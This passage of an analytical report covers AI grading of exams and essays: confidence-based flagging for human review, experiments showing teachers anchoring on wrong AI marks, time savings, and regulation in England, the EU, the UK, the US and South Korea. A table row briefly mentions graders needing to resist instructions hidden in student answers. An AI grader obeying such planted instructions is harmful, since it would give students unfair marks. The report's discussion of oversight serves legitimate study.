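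A system described in *CHiLLER* (2026) appears to need far less checking by teachers. It sent them 16.1% of answers and caught 75% of the large errors, nearly five times as many as a random selection of the same size would catch. But the test had only 180 answers, of which teachers received 29, and there were presumably few large errors. If there were eight and the system caught six, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

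*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes two earlier methods for choosing the threshold. Funayama and colleagues used a trial set of marked answers to find a threshold that kept the machine's errors within a limit. Another team maximised Youden's index, which here is the share of wrong marks that get flagged minus the share of right marks that get flagged. In the example of 10,000 scripts, that would be 60% minus about 24%, or 0.36. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed errors and a percentage point of needless reviews, so it is a poor choice for a high-stakes exam, where a missed error does much more harm. Both methods come from research on smaller fine-tuned models, and little research has yet been done on thresholds for large prompted ones.

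Disagreement between several models could also be used to flag marks that may be wrong. It worked well for Yeadon and colleagues on school physics but worse than chance on essays, and it can't reveal errors that the models share. Sapkota and Murshed propose having a model compare small random groups of marked answers to the same question and flag similar reasoning that received different marks. This copies what careful examiners do, but Sapkota and Murshed haven't tested it.

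Answers that are hard for a machine to grade tend to be hard for people too, which limits the value of even good flags. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), experienced teachers marked 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. Their QWK with the official marks was 0.68 on the essays where the machine was least confident, compared with averages over all the essays of 0.71 without the machine's help and 0.77 with it. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in flagged scripts than in ordinary ones.

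### What markers do when they see the machine's mark

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Anchoring is the more general tendency of people's answers to shift towards any number they see before deciding, whatever its source. The largest experiment on teachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), recruited 1,339 of them in Greece.

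Each teacher saw a short exercise in their own subject, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the fair mark was 2. About half the teachers read that the suggestion came from a colleague, and the rest read that it came from an AI system. All the teachers then gave their own mark.

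| Version | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues report that teachers ended up 22% further from the fair mark when a harsh suggestion was labelled as coming from an AI. This difference of 0.30 marks comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 marks, or 14%. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.10 to 0.50 marks, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The label made no significant difference when the suggestion was lenient.

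The effect of the label matters less than the size of the error that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 marks out. On average, the teachers were 1.4 to 1.9 marks out, even though they had a list of the correct answers. The suggested mark probably anchored their judgment, but the experiment can't confirm this because every teacher saw one. Some might have given the weak exercise a generous 4 without any suggestion.

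Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent and so discouraged corrections. This fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions. They also measured these opinions after the teachers had chosen a mark. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the three researchers, said in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that an exam body could solve the problem by choosing reviewers who know computers well.

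A smaller experiment, reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), did include people who saw no AI suggestion. Practising tutors and members of the public judged the quality of tutors' responses to students. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw it made the wrong decision 66% of the time, and members of the public 76%. People who saw no suggestion were wrong significantly less often on those questions. A wrong suggestion can therefore make reviewers less accurate than no suggestion, at least on yes-or-no judgements like these.

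In a randomised experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less engaged when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Marking software that takes one click to approve a grade but requires a written reason to change it would create the same incentive. People with a low opinion of AI corrected more suggestions, including some that were right, but were still more accurate overall. This last result is weaker because over half the participants skipped the questions about attitudes, although it fits the Greek finding about teachers who are confident with technology.

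Seeing a machine's marks can also help human markers. In the experiment with the Chinese essays, 10 trainee teachers and 5 experienced ones first marked all 50 essays alone. They then saw the machine's marks, confidence and explanations, and could revise their own marks. The trainees' QWK rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.77, which could be chance. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* describes the trainees as having reached expert level, but finding no significant difference between groups of 10 and 5 people is weak evidence that the groups were equal.

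On these essays, the machine's marks alone had an agreement score of 0.73 with the official marks, higher than the trainees achieved with its help. Its developers had trained it on official marks from the same exams, so some of its advantage may come from fitting those markers' habits. The experienced teachers' marks also moved closer together after they saw the machine's, which the paper counts as a gain in consistency, but anchoring on the machine's marks would have produced the same pattern. A control group that reviewed its own marks without seeing the machine's would have shown how much of the improvement came from the second look.

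There is more research on how radiologists use AI predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own judgment when both were partly based on the same evidence. A marker could easily make the second mistake. Someone who is impressed by a long, fluent essay and then sees a high machine mark may feel doubly sure of the essay's quality, even though the machine's mark also reflected length and fluency.

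### The experiments that are missing

Exam bodies most need an experiment in which trained examiners mark real exam scripts for hours, with machine marks shown to some and hidden from others. None of these studies did this. Fatigue might make examiners rely on the machine more, and unclear answers might make them trust their own judgement more, so the Greek result could be too high or too low for real marking.

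Two registered trials would fill part of the gap. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* is designed to compare teachers who see no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with an explanation. *Teacher Biases and AI* has teachers mark a real script with or without access to AI, and varies the student's name. Neither appears to have published results yet.

Exam bodies can estimate $d$, the share of wrong machine marks that reviewers correct, without waiting for more studies. English exam boards already include scripts with a known mark in each examiner's allocation, and they could add known wrong machine marks to a review queue in the same way. With 100 such scripts, the estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to tell whether reviewers catch 90% of errors or 50%, and the results could also show whether they do worse late in the day. The exam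 body would have to restore the correct marks afterwards.

Having reviewers enter their own mark before they see the machine's would prevent them from anchoring on it. It would also remove most of the saving, because a person would then be marking every script in full.

### Whether checking saves time

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives an example of the workload that tempts lecturers to use AI. A lecturer who marks fifty 1,500-word essays and gives 200 words of feedback on each has to read 75,000 words and write 10,000. At 250 words a minute for reading and 20 for writing, that would take about 5 hours of reading and more than 8 of writing.

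If AI drafted the marks and feedback and the lecturer still read everything, the job would take less than 6 hours, plus time for corrections. Nearly all of the saving would come from not having to write the feedback. But OpRaise found that AI feedback was three to eight times as long as human feedback. At five times the length, reading it would bring the total back above 8 hours. In a national exam, where examiners write little or no feedback, having them approve each AI mark would save hardly any time unless they stopped reading the answers properly.

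These are rough calculations, and there are few measurements. The experienced teachers in the essay experiment rated the machine's help with efficiency at 4.4 out of 5, but this was their impression in a questionnaire. They had also marked every essay before seeing the machine's marks, so the procedure could only have added to their work. Raikote and colleagues report the share of answers that can be left to the machine, which isn't the same as the share of time saved. If people mark half the answers, and those take 50% longer than average because they are harder, marking time falls by a quarter.

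Answering students' questions about their grades may take up some of the time that AI grading saves teachers. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers valued the quick first feedback, and one likened the software to a new teaching assistant. But an English teacher said students came to ask whether the grade was accurate and what it meant, and the teacher then had to go back and judge the work anyway.

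### What staff and students accept

OpRaise held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students from the three universities in the marking study. Participants saw examples of feedback written by people and by AI, and struggled to tell them apart when the two were the same length. After the researchers revealed the source, participants disagreed about which was better. Some preferred the longer, more detailed feedback that the AI systems produce when they have no word limit, and others thought it would put them off.

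The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* adds that "not everyone appreciated" the AI feedback once they knew its source. This suggests that knowing the source made some people value the feedback less, but neither account gives ratings from before and after they were told. The finding also does not prove that people cannot tell the two kinds of feedback apart. If 25 people each guessed the source of one example and about half were right, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

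Students' objections were not only about quality. The university quotes a team member saying that many students would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, while the report attributes this view to "some" of the 11. One student from Manchester Metropolitan said that if they worked hard on an essay and got terrible feedback from an AI, it might feel as if nobody important had received the essay. Participants tolerated and sometimes welcomed differences between human markers, but were less forgiving of differences between human and machine marks.

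Some students may be more willing to use AI for practice. A science teacher in the school study reported that students liked the idea of using an AI grade to check their work before handing it in.

Teachers are cautious as well. In the Greek survey, 48% used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. But on a scale from −5 to 5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.0, and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.3. Three-quarters of the written reservations concerned moral matters, such as whether AI would consider a pupil's illness or family circumstances. More accurate software wouldn't resolve that concern, though the concern applies less to national exams, where examiners usually don't know the student and are supposed to mark only what is on the page.

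People's acceptance of a grading system is a poor guide to its accuracy. Some of OpRaise's participants thought people would have more confidence in the software if the university avoided the term "AI marking" and described it as a specialised tool for psychology essays, although this would not change the marks it gave. People can also value one part of a system while rejecting another. In *When LLMs Help* (2026), teaching assistants disagreed substantially with a model about the marks for mathematical proofs, yet found its feedback useful on work with major errors. Most of the instructors who tried *CoGrader* (2025), a tool for assessing project reports, liked it as a source of ideas and structure, but some had concerns about the reliability of its output.

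The Greek teachers distrusted AI grading and still left much of its error uncorrected, so disapproval isn't a safeguard either. OpRaise's advisory board wants people to keep final authority over every mark. That authority depends on staff staying good at marking, and the report warns that lecturers who mark less may lose the skill. A university that has already moved its staff and money elsewhere could then struggle to collect reliable human marks for checking the AI, or to return to human marking.

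## Laws and regulators' rules

OpRaise's advisory board wants humans to have authority over marks at universities, and the law already requires something close to this for England's school exams. Elsewhere, the law mostly regulates how exam bodies use a machine marker and doesn't stop it from marking alone.

### England's rule against AI as the only marker

Ofqual (2026) reports that it regulates 248 awarding organisations, the bodies that set exams and issue qualifications. They issued 11.8 million certificates in the 2024–25 academic year, including GCSEs, A levels and vocational qualifications. Every awarding organisation must follow Ofqual's General Conditions of Recognition.

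In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to tell the awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks these conditions. In its policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explains that marking decisions require human-based judgement. It also takes a precautionary view, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair.

The requirement for human judgement rests on a definition that doesn't mention AI. Ofqual's *Section J* defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and uses criteria to make judgements about a student's attainment. "Person" here seems to mean an individual, since judging a student's attainment is something an individual examiner does. An exam board could make the apparently weak argument that the board is the assessor and the AI is only its tool, because elsewhere in the document "person" includes companies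 unless the context suggests otherwise. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, guidance from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, takes the definition to mean a person who is able to make judgements, and says the rule also applies where schools or colleges do the marking.

The rule covers only marking software that Ofqual counts as AI, meaning a system that can go beyond its original purpose and make decisions without a person. Computer marking that follows rules fixed by human experts falls outside this definition, so a program that gives a mark for the word "oxygen" is allowed. A feature-based engine like Page's is harder to classify, because experts choose the features but a regression sets their weights.

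Awarding organisations can still use AI to check human marking. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) also describes marker training as a promising use. Teachers and lecturers who mark coursework for a qualification may also have some AI help, but they remain fully accountable for the marks and feedback, according to City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*. Ofqual published a new version of its policy on 16 July 2026. According to its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, the regulatory approach "remains the same".

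Bauckham, the chief regulator, told the House of Commons Education Committee on 13 January 2026 that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He warned that the appeals system, in which a second person reviews the marking, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

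One difficulty is deciding what the reviewer should do. In GCSEs and A levels, a reviewer may change a mark only to correct an error, and a mark that an examiner could reasonably have given isn't an error. Suppose a machine gives an essay 12 and the reviewer would have given it 15. If 12 is reasonable, the student keeps it, even though no examiner chose it. Marking the essay afresh would give the student a human judgement, but it would give students who appeal a second chance that others don't get.

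### Academic judgement at UK universities

Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees, so its rule doesn't stop a university from using a model to mark essays. The legal risk comes from student complaints. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the complaints body for England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), from ruling on academic judgement. Courts have also been reluctant to do so. According to Wonkhe, they have called any view of their own on a student's degree class "jejune and inappropriate".

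The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. Wonkhe argues that "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate. In a case summary from July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied this, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI detection tool. A university that openly used AI to mark the dissertation could not have defended itself by denying that it used AI.

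This is a commentator's argument, not a ruling. Universities could reply that in a machine-marked multiple-choice test, the academic judgement went into the questions and the answer key, and nobody expects a lecturer to mark the answers by hand. The same could apply to short factual answers marked against a detailed rubric. The reply is much less convincing for essays, where most of the judgement lies in deciding how well the work meets the criteria. The protection is therefore most doubtful for essays, on which human markers also disagree most.

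A lecturer's approval would strengthen the university's position only if the lecturer had formed a view of the work. Even without the protection, the OIA would be unlikely to choose a mark itself and more likely to recommend that an academic mark the work again.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which are legal but regulated. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its education entry includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level. Legislators included these systems because they can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. The entry also covers systems whose results are only used to steer a student's learning, so it can apply to much more than final exams.

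The Act binds providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it can also bind companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so it would cover an American company that marks exams for a Belgian university. A university that turns a general chatbot into a grader can itself become the provider, which has heavier duties. The chatbot's maker may share the responsibility. According to DLA Piper's (2026) reading of the European Commission's draft guidelines, companies that market a general model for high-risk uses may not escape the high-risk classification by excluding those uses in their terms of service.

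| Subject | Main duty | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The provider must achieve an appropriate level and state it in the instructions, with the measures used | Which measure to use, and what level is enough for an exam |
| Security | The system must resist attempts to change its output, which would include instructions hidden in an answer | How many attacks may succeed |
| Records | The system must log events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Whether the log must show what a human reviewer read |
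| Human oversight | Overseers must have the competence and authority to override or stop the system, and must be aware of automation bias | How many answers they must read |
| Explanation | A person significantly affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it | How closely the explanation must match the model's actual workings |

A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy by stating a QWK of 0.75 in the instructions, although this figure would not reveal compression. The provider must also manage risks to fundamental rights and check the training data for bias. Unlike the 2012 framework, the Act sets no limit on the difference between groups.

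### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, doesn't materially influence the decision, and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives the example of a tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. This is very similar to the checking of human markers that Ofqual supports.

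Handwriting recognition may not qualify for the exemption, even though converting a page into text is a narrow task, because a transcript that silently corrects a student's arithmetic can change the mark. A provider that claims the exemption should test whether transcription errors change students' marks. The Act requires the provider to document why the system isn't high-risk.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or behaviour. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* says the exemption also excludes complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions. This should make it harder for a developer to split a grader into several small tools and claim the exemption for each.

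A high-risk AI grader remains high-risk even if a person approves its marks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement is one of the duties for high-risk systems and doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines, published in draft on 19 May, are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

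### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in education, from 2 December 2027. The later date of 2 August 2028 is for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so it doesn't apply to ordinary marking software.

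The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance harder than expected. Exam bodies therefore still have little official detail on how to demonstrate accuracy.

The same amendment makes it easier to test for group bias. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, under strict safeguards and only where necessary. An exam body that deploys an AI grader could therefore use disability data to check whether the grader marks disabled students too low.

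Grading systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although the 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. It isn't clear whether replacing a grader's language model would count as a significant design change. It should, because two models can mark the same scripts very differently.

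### Data protection

Data protection law already applies to machine marking, even if the AI Act's timetable changes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Nowak* case that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Grading a practice quiz would rarely have such effects, but grading a university entrance exam almost certainly would. The right doesn't apply if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises the decision, or a contract with the person makes it necessary. With consent or a contract, the person must still be able to contest the decision, give their own view and have a human intervene. Consent is a doubtful basis for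 automatically grading a compulsory exam, because a student who can't refuse hasn't consented freely.

An exam body can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every mark without checking it. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a machine's mark could be an automated decision if the university that formally awards the result nearly always accepts it.

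The UK loosened its version of this rule in February 2026, when the provisions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. These might apply to an essay in which a student describes an illness or a religious belief, even if the exam body never asked for that information.

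In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ofqual's stricter rule also applies to regulated qualifications in England. For a university that wants to mark essays with AI, data protection law is now less of an obstacle than the question of academic judgement.

### The United States and South Korea

American federal law regulates the quality of state tests more than the use of AI in marking them. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires states to test schoolchildren in reading, mathematics and science with valid and reliable tests. The US Department of Education has outside experts review each state's evidence that its tests meet the requirements. Under the department's 2018 guide, states must document standardised scoring procedures that produce reliable and meaningful results. In practice, this means comparing the machine's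 scores with human ones when essays are marked by machine. The guide sets no national minimum for agreement between the two and doesn't require a person to read every answer.

States therefore make most of the important choices. Each state decides how many machine-marked answers people will check. In Texas, the right to a human rescore comes from the state's own procedures.

The federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act offers little help to a student with a disputed mark. Parents can use it to ask a school to correct inaccurate records, but not to challenge the judgement behind a grade. The Act would help if a school recorded a 6 as a 0, but probably not if the grading software had scored the essay 0.

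South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, more than 22 months before the EU's education duties are due to apply. Under the Act, evaluating pupils from early childhood to secondary education may count as a "high-impact" use of AI. Unlike the EU's education entry, this category doesn't mention universities. Companies that supply high-impact systems must manage risks, keep documents, arrange human supervision and explain the system's results and main criteria as far as technically feasible. The feasibility condition matters for language models because their explanations are unreliable. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

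### How much human involvement is enough

Suppose an exam body uses a language model to mark 100,000 scripts. People re-mark a random 10%, and any student can ask for a human review.

| Rules | Could the exam body do this? |
|---|---|
| Ofqual's conditions, for a regulated qualification | No, because AI would be the only marker of about 90,000 scripts |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the provider and the exam body meet their duties |
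| EU data protection law | Only under one of the exceptions to Article 22 |
| UK data protection law | Yes, with safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| US federal review of state tests | Yes, with adequate evidence |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, for school exams | Probably, with human supervision and explanations |

The answers differ partly because the rules protect different things. Ofqual's conditions call for human judgement in marking, while the AI Act requires that people can supervise the system and step in. How data protection law applies depends on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision about an individual student.

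If an examiner saw every script and approved 200 machine marks an hour, each script would get 18 seconds. At 250 words a minute, that is enough to read 75 words, a quarter of a 300-word essay. AI would no longer formally be the only marker, but no person would have judged most of each essay. Under European data protection guidelines, this would probably count as a token gesture. Ofqual hasn't said how much human involvement it would require, and Williamson calls the type and degree needed for accountability "a key regulatory question".

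None of these laws or conditions sets a minimum share of wrong marks that reviewers have to catch. Exam bodies could measure that share by planting errors. This would be a better rule than a minimum reading time, which would be easy to enforce but which an examiner could meet by leaving a script open without reading it.
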